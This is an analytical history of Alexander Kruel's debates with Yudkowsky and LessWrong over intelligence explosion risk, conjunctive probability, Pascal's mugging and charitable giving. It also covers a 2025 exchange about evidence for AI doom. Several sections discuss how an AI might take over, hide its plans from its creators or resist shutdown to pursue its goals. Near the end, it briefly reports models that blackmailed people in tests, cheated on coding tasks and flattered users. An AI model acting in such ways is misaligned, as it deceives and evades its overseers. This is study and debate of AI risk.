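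### Could a hundred experts conquer Rome?

Kruel thought self-improvement might be physically possible but impractical, like producing antimatter in quantity. Half a gram of antimatter would match the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb but would take two billion years to produce. Modern chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars, so without advanced nanotechnology, he argued, an AI would depend on the whole world economy for better hardware. It could not use the intelligence it would gain from that hardware to obtain the hardware in the first place.

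One reader proposed that the AI could borrow the money through a convincing front company. Kruel thought that building a new Intel would take years of dealing with real people, and that the AI's creators would notice. Yudkowsky's better answer was that the AI would start by rewriting its software and renting or stealing existing computers. This avoids the circularity but leaves open how much the AI could improve through software alone.

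To show how little knowledge achieves without industry, Kruel imagined sending 100 leading scientists and military strategists back in time to fight the Roman Empire. Even if each had a machine gun, they would run out of ammunition and be unable to make more, because that takes a whole technological civilisation.

One commenter replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", referring to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs and who had climbed a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder when they ran short. Another commenter defended Kruel, arguing that a volcano and a pocket knife will not yield a tank, and that even an engineer who enslaved a continent could not make a computer chip within a century, which would give the Romans a hundred years to stop him. A supporter of the Spanish example answered that an emulated mind could spend thousands of subjective years planning. As a third commenter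 pointed out, this didn't meet the objection, because the century would be spent building things, and thinking faster does not speed up other people's work.

The Spaniards had the help of local allies and smallpox, so their victory is not evidence that knowledge alone is enough to win. But it does show that a small group can use a society's own people against it, which Kruel's thought experiment omits.

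Yvain, now better known as Scott Alexander, objected to the analogy in *How would you take over Rome?* because modern people are not much more intelligent than the Romans were, whereas the AI would be more intelligent than us, and because Rome had nothing like a nuclear launch system to hack. He then asked readers how they would conquer Rome alone, starting in AD 1 with all human knowledge as of 2012. Readers proposed selling penicillin, founding a religion and befriending the future emperor Tiberius. Others pointed out that a printing press is no use without cheap paper, and that Tiberius reportedly executed a craftsman who had shown him unbreakable glass. One estimated that a time traveller's chances would be much better than an average Roman's but still not good.

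Kruel was right that applying knowledge requires tools. But the visitors in his example have almost none of the tools they know how to use, while an AI would start out in the world that built it, where factories and laboratories already take orders online.

### Could it hide its plans?

Any plan for world domination would also have to escape notice, which Kruel thought nearly impossible. To improve itself without changing its goals, an AI must understand its own workings and predict what its successors will do. If it can do that, he asked, why couldn't its creators use the same methods to predict the AI? Unlike humans, who are black boxes to one another, an artificial agent could be examined directly, and he wrote that "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection."

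His dilemma assumes that improving a mind requires understanding it. Natural selection improved brains with no understanding involved, and AI companies improve neural networks by training them on more data, without knowing how the trained networks work. Engineers can read every number in a network and still not know what it will do.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what those numbers do, have since explained parts of some models, but not the whole of any large one. Kruel's claim therefore fails for these systems, although researchers can look inside them in ways they cannot with people. His dilemma still leaves a difficulty for the AI, because if nobody understands how the AI works, the AI may not either, and it would then risk building a successor with different goals.

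### Why would it want the universe?

Kruel accepted that an AI would not care about people unless it was designed to. He thought it would not seek conquest either, because nobody would have designed it to act as fast as possible or on the largest possible scale. An AI with a simple goal, such as computing digits of pi, would in his view probably "bob up and down as slowly as possible". If Apple built a machine to answer questions, he expected it to give good answers in reasonable time, not to turn the universe into computers to make sure that 1 + 1 is 2. He argued that engineers skilled enough to build something that could take over the universe would hardly forget to limit its time, space and energy.

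Kruel was right that commercial products come with limits. A commenter objected that people want machines to work quickly and build them that way, so few would bob up and down for long. But Kruel was wrong that an AI would not care about being turned off unless explicitly programmed to. If an AI ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips they contain, and being turned off means fewer paperclips, it already has a reason to stay on. Designers can try to write a goal without that side effect, but this is the kind of work the institute said somebody needed to do.

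### Multiplying the premises

From his five premises Kruel wrote

$$P(\text{FOOM}) = P(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3 \wedge P_4 \wedge P_5)$$

and concluded that the case for a hard takeoff was "strongly conjunctive", meaning that it fails if any one premise fails. He put no numbers into the formula, though in the November post he had doubted that the probability was "easily larger than 1%".

If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, together they have a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. In general, though, the formula expands to

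$$P(P_1)\,P(P_2 \mid P_1)\,P(P_3 \mid P_1 \wedge P_2)\cdots P(P_5 \mid P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_4)$$

so each premise needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. If P1 has a probability of 0.8 and each later premise has 0.95 given those before it, the result is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 0.65.

Kruel's P3 implies P1 and P2, because whatever is economically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. All three premises together are exactly as probable as P3 alone, so listing them separately lengthens the argument without making an explosion any less likely. His real doubts were about cost, what an AI would do by default, and how soon general AI would come.

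Kruel had worked out the conjunction argument in November in reply to Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had given an intelligence explosion a fair probability because, like the evolution of eyes, it could come about by many paths. He made this argument in a draft of *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter he published with his colleague Anna Salamon in 2012. Kruel replied with the example of Mary, who might go to the supermarket because she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. Any one of these reasons is enough, but she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. Likewise, the total probability of all the paths to an explosion cannot exceed the probability of a premise they all share.

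This is correct, and it is the best part of his argument. But someone still has to identify the shared premises and estimate their probabilities. One reader pointed out that the same claim can logically be written as a list of alternatives or a list of requirements, so its form doesn't show how probable it is. Another spent ten minutes listing requirements and came up with four. He gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98% and said the fourth was the problem the institute was trying to solve.

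Kruel also argued that defining terms like "general intelligence" precisely would reveal more and more premises and so lower the probability. Karnofsky, whom he quoted at the top of the post, had already warned that people can break any prediction into indefinitely many parts. Listing the pressure, humidity and temperature that rain requires does not lower the chance of rain tomorrow.

The formula also covers only one way AI could cause a disaster. A commenter noted that an AI could be dangerous without improving itself, by copying itself onto the world's existing computers. Suppose there is a 33% chance that an intelligence explosion produces an AI beyond human control, and an independent 20% chance that a slower process does. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.67 × 0.8, or 46%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a scenario that doesn't require an AI to become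 superhuman overnight. In it, AI brings about a century of technological progress in a few years, and the dangers include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

Abram Demski, the doctoral student whom Kruel had interviewed, did assign probabilities to such a list. He thought that a human-level AI would be quite likely to cause extinction if it pursued long-term goals of its own (0.1), had not been socialised (0.1), got hold of spare computing power on the internet (0.9), had a goal very bad for humans (0.5) and had no equally capable peers (0.1). He first calculated the product as .000045, but a reader noticed that he had included an extra factor of 0.1, and he corrected the result to .00045. He rounded this up to .001 because he had described "a fairly narrow scenario" and expected other scenarios to add to the risk.

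Demski's conditions were not independent either. He thought that an AI with peers was more likely to become socialised. If an AI without peers had a 50% chance of not being socialised, instead of 10%, his product would be five times as large. Many AIs could also still be dangerous if most of them had bad goals. Demski had his own doubts about the method. He had multiplied together factors that might reduce the risk, so each one could only lower the estimate, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

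## Pascal's mugging, required reading and the end of the dispute, 2012–2014

Even someone who accepted all of Kruel's premises about an intelligence explosion could doubt that the Singularity Institute deserved a donation. In the second half of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel granted those premises for the sake of argument and named four more that he thought a donor needed:

- P6: The institute can solve the problem of friendly AI.
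- P7: Its work does not increase the risks from AI.
- P8: Its work does not make outcomes worse than extinction more likely.
- P9: It makes sense to support the institute now.

P6 matters because the largest risk is not always the best one to work on. Kruel supposed that unfriendly AI had a 60% chance of wiping out humanity, and that some other danger had a 10% chance even if AI proved harmless. Let *A* be the chance that work on friendly AI succeeds and *B* the chance that work on the other danger does. AI work is then no better than the alternative when

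$$0.6A \le 0.1B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad A \le \tfrac{1}{6}B$$

If *B* is 30%, friendly AI research needs more than a 5% chance of success to come out ahead.

This calculation undervalues AI research, because people who survive the other danger must still survive AI. If the two risks are independent, humanity has a 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, chance of surviving both. Removing the AI risk raises that to 90%, a gain of 54 percentage points, while removing the other risk raises it to only 40%, a gain of 4. AI research therefore breaks even at about a thirteenth of *B*, or 2.2% in the example. A donor would also want to know how much an extra dollar changes each chance, which depends on how much money each cause already has.

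Kruel doubted that the institute could meet even a low standard, since nobody seemed to know how to begin getting an AI to recognise humans as special. He worried that research on friendly AI would also help people build unfriendly AI, and that spies might steal the research. An AI that was almost friendly might keep people alive in terrible conditions. On P9 he quoted Karnofsky, who thought that by the time anyone needed such research, somebody would probably have a tool that could do it far more efficiently.

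One reader objected that P9 was the conclusion Kruel wanted to test, that P6 was unnecessary because the institute might help by stopping others from building dangerous AI, and that P7 was too strict because an organisation can add to some risks and still reduce the total. These objections are right, but they don't refute Kruel's main point that someone can believe in the danger and still doubt the charity. He said in the comments that if he allocated the world's resources, the institute would get a share, but that he would not choose it if he could fund only one cause. Under Yudkowsky's 2010 advice that small donors should fund only the best option, that meant giving it nothing. Kruel called his opinion "highly volatile" and said that at times he had thought the institute the best choice of all.

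### Pascal's mugging

Kruel also distrusted multiplying probabilities by payoffs when the stakes were enormous. A one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁶, or a million lives. By the expected-utility rule, taking that chance is a thousand times better than saving 1,000 people for certain, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

Yudkowsky had described an extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to kill an immense number of simulated people. In Yudkowsky's later version, the stranger promises to save people instead. The name comes from Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt that God exists.

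The natural answer is that the stranger is lying and that bigger promises are less believable, but Yudkowsky saw that a standard way of assigning probabilities doesn't make them unbelievable fast enough. This method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every bit of information needed to specify it. A story that takes 332 bits starts at about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. But the stranger can just as easily promise to save a googolplex, a 1 followed by a googol zeros. Cancelling that promise would take a story more than a googol bits long, but a googolplex can be described briefly. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but he would not have paid.

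In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Kruel quoted Yudkowsky's remark that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than give the mugger five dollars. Kruel thought that if Yudkowsky could reject a calculation because its result was absurd, donors could do the same when someone multiplied the risk from AI by the value of colonising distant galaxies. He accepted that AI had at least a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, which is hard to reconcile with his doubt in November 2011 that the probability of an intelligence explosion was easily above 1%. But he rejected the chain of further inferences that people built on the risk, and the enormous value those inferences gave to friendly AI.

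He also asked where the reasoning would stop. If humanity built a friendly AI, the same reasoning would imply that people should give it all their resources to look for a way to outlive the universe, because even a small chance of success would have effectively infinite value. One goal would always crowd out everything else people care about. Kruel's solution was to draw "a lot of arbitrary lines" and refuse to follow an argument past them.

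Yudkowsky replied that anyone who rejects a conclusion ought to be able to name the faulty premise or step. A commenter objected that he could dismiss a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding its flaw. He can do so because physics provides overwhelming independent evidence against such machines, but there is no comparable evidence against friendly AI. Kruel admitted that he could not name a faulty step, but pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't name one in Pascal's mugging either. He added that a conclusion resting on many premises can be improbable even if each is probable, so a critic need not find a false one.

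Another commenter proposed capping utility. If no outcome can be worth more than saving ten billion lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of anything is worth at most one life, and saving 1,000 people for certain is worth far more. The drawback is that extra lives count for less and less as the total approaches the cap.

### Is the probability of AI risk tiny?

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with the mugger was wrong. He had argued in an earlier essay, "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy", that the wager fails because its probability is low, not because its stakes are high, and that it is a mistake to assume a low probability just because the stakes are high. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now used it for any charity with very high stakes. He expected people alive before an intelligence explosion to have "medium-sized opportunities"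 to affect the whole future, so they would have no reason to bother with tiny probabilities.

Yudkowsky also considered a fix, based on a suggestion by Robin Hanson, that lowers the starting probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would let someone affect. This defeats the mugger, but even if the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, a person who follows the rule must still refuse to believe that the mugger can save a googolplex lives, because human senses cannot take in enough evidence to overcome odds that long. The rule is less severe for AI. Yudkowsky estimated that about 100 billion humans might decide the fate of some 10⁸⁰ future lives, and he put the starting probability of being in such a position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and he reckoned that our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

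Yudkowsky was right that a 20% risk is far larger than the tiny probability in the mugger's offer. But a donor needs to know the chance that the money will make a difference, which is much smaller. Suppose the risk is 20%, the institute will spend $10 million in all, and that spending gives it a 1% chance of removing the risk. A donation of $1,000 pays for a ten-thousandth of the work, so it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in five million. With seven billion people alive, that saves 1,400 expected lives, not counting future generations or galaxies. If the institute's chance of success is one in a million, the figure falls to 0.14 lives. The estimate depends much more on the institute's competence than on the galaxies, and Kruel and Yudkowsky had very little data about that competence.

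Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, concentrated on that competence. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. In August 2011 he had already warned donors against taking expected-value estimates literally. Every estimate contains some error, and a surprisingly high one probably errs in the charity's favour. Suppose that the true values of charities vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of *s*, and that an estimate *x* has an error with a standard deviation of *e*. If both follow bell curves, the best guess at the true value is

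$$x \cdot \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With *s* = 10, an estimate of 100 shrinks to 50 if *e* is 10, and to about 1 if *e* is 100. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.1, so a mugger gains nothing by making a larger and vaguer promise. These results depend heavily on the assumption of bell curves, and if a few charities are thousands of times better than average, estimates should shrink much less. Still, Kruel lacked this kind of rule. It bases the discount on the reliability of the estimate rather than on a feeling that the conclusion is absurd, and good evidence can overcome the discount.

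### Did a critic have to read the Sequences?

The argument over required reading resumed in the comments on Kruel's March 2012 post. Scott Alexander asked whether Kruel had read the Sequences, and joked that the question might confirm every negative stereotype of LessWrong. Kruel said that reading them would take him half a year and that he would rather improve his mathematics. He asked whether people without the time to read hundreds of posts had to stay out of the discussion and, if so, why LessWrong didn't also exclude everyone who could not follow the theory of AIXI and Gödel machines.

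Alexander answered that it would be rude to exclude him, but that someone who had not read the best arguments for a view was less likely to be right in rejecting it. He contrasted a theologian who unfairly refuses to listen to an atheist until she has read every theologian since St Augustine with a neurosurgeon who sensibly ignores advice on technique from someone with no medical training. Alexander was not sure what separated the two cases, or which was closer to Kruel's.

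Outsiders can check a neurosurgeon's results by counting the patients who recover, but nobody could check the institute's forecasts that way in 2012, so on this subject the Sequences were closer to theology. An expert can also usually say which part of the literature answers a question. When Kruel asked which posts had changed Alexander's mind, Alexander looked down the list and could not find any that argued directly for the danger. He guessed that they had influenced him indirectly, by improving his reasoning or by persuading him that their author was very smart. He still recommended them warmly, and pointed Kruel to the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

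Kruel thought he had read about 30 posts. He had found no flaws in them, but said he felt there were "huge flaws", which is a poor basis for a year and a half of public criticism. His better evidence was that reading the Sequences did not reliably produce agreement. He named five people who, he said, had read them and still disagreed about AI risk: Hanson, Karnofsky, Ben Goertzel, the mathematical physicist John Baez, and Katja Grace, a former visiting fellow at the institute. (Alexander doubted that Goertzel had read them all.)

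Kruel also cited a survey of LessWrong members that Alexander had run. In it, 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% ranked unfriendly AI as the most fearsome existential risk. At least 57% of those who had read that much must therefore have chosen something else. But a person can fear a pandemic more and still want research on friendly AI, as one commenter said he did.

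Two months later, Karnofsky gave Kruel stronger support. He had read the vast majority of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them, but found them largely irrelevant to his own objections. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser acknowledged that, before September 2011, people who wanted a plain explanation of AI risk had to read either an academic chapter or the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words. He could now send them to *Facing the Singularity*, a short online series.

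### How LessWrong received the two critics

A few readers admired Kruel's March post, and one said it set "a new standard" for scepticism about the institute. Others found it exhausting. One complained of a "shotgun" approach that listed Kruel's every thought unfiltered. Another believed that posts against the community's orthodoxy deserved extra attention, but counted at least a dozen problems on a first reading. A third said Kruel kept repackaging the same arguments when only a new insight would change anyone's mind. Kruel conceded to Gwern that some of his premises overlapped, but lost some sympathy by also accusing Gwern of lying about what he had written.

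Kruel had also compiled a web page of Yudkowsky's most provocative statements, and several members called it cherry-picking. He replied that each quotation linked to its context. Gwern asked how many visitors would click the links, and whether Kruel had measured it.

Karnofsky's critique appeared on LessWrong in May 2012 and was harsher than Kruel's in some ways. He thought an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would turn out as badly as an unfriendly one more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred of the best experts had checked the design. He preferred "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps, calculating a route and showing it to the user instead of driving the car. Like Kruel, he considered the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears". He also said its staff had shown no evidence of superior rationality, and that withholding money would probably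 help its mission more than donating.

The post nevertheless reached 323 points. Yudkowsky began *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* by thanking Karnofsky for a "rare gift". Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He added that when he became executive director, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

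LessWrong could welcome severe criticism, so Kruel's suggestion that its members acted like a cult to protect their beliefs was unfair. Karnofsky had done the reading, kept to three main objections and promised to consider up to 50,000 words of official reply. He also spoke for an organisation that could direct donations, so the institute had good reason to listen. Kruel had no such standing, and some of his points got less attention than they deserved. He was one of nine people whom Karnofsky thanked for comments on a draft of the later critique.

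### The withdrawal in November 2014

By 2014 the dispute had become largely personal. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Kruel said he wanted to end it and offered to post a statement endorsed by MIRI (the former Singularity Institute) at the top of any of his blog posts. He thought he had very likely misrepresented people, but said he had never done so deliberately. He had written most of his posts and comments in a hurry.

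Muehlhauser was not sure MIRI wanted to add counterclaims to Kruel's blog. He mostly wished Kruel were more consistently constructive, and described Kruel's work as a mixture of "kinda fair criticisms", deliberate straw men and irrelevant personal attacks. As an example of a straw man, he cited the charge that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology. Kruel then deleted the page of quotations and a post about Yudkowsky and apologised for both, and Muehlhauser thanked him.

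Yudkowsky offered two ways to end the quarrel. Kruel could put a statement of regret at the top of his posts, and Yudkowsky would treat him as if they were starting over. Or Kruel could delete his site and stop discussing MIRI, and Yudkowsky would stop mentioning him. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would tell people who brought up Kruel's name that he had carried on a one-sided vendetta.

Kruel kept the site, which he had run since 2001 and was mostly about other things, but he removed many more posts and edited others to remove mentions of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong. He added a note to his "about" page, adapted from Yudkowsky's wording, that called Yudkowsky "a decent and honest person with no ill intent" and expressed regret for quoting him selectively. Yudkowsky said he had no time to check the changes, but would take them as a possible sign of good faith and not speak ill of Kruel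 unless something new went wrong. He also strongly advised Kruel to stop discussing these subjects online.

Not everyone was satisfied. One commenter noticed that Kruel had replaced some of the names with "AI risk advocates" and thought this made the posts more insidious. A doctoral student in philosophy said he had lost a month or two of work because of the quotations, since people had advised him not to cite Yudkowsky and he had to attribute the ideas to others. That loss came from the quotations rather than from Kruel's arguments about AI. The note of regret did not withdraw those arguments, and the main LessWrong posts in which he made them are still available.

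### The demand for evidence in 2025

Kruel had complained in 2010 that he could not tell the institute's reasoning from well-made fiction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They objected that the book's main chapter on why AI would turn out hostile had long stories about aliens and an imaginary company but almost no experimental evidence. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and have a stake in the answer, since they say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

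Barnett and colleagues' demand is more reasonable than Kruel's was, because researchers can now test powerful AI systems. They asked for a theory that makes predictions about existing models, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away good behaviour by saying that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. One could use the same reasoning to dismiss a colleague's home-made cookies as a possible poisoning plot. Barnett and colleagues also expected AI to become more powerful gradually, so that developers could correct mistakes along the way, as Kruel had hoped in 2012.

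Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. Barnett and colleagues replied that this behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. But people can be dangerous too, and if both kindness and blackmail count as human, Barnett and colleagues' own theory is also hard to refute.

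A commenter defended arguments from logic, saying that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable and that critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial. Both points are fair, but the first would excuse any lack of evidence unless its proponents say what they would expect to see in weaker systems if they were wrong.
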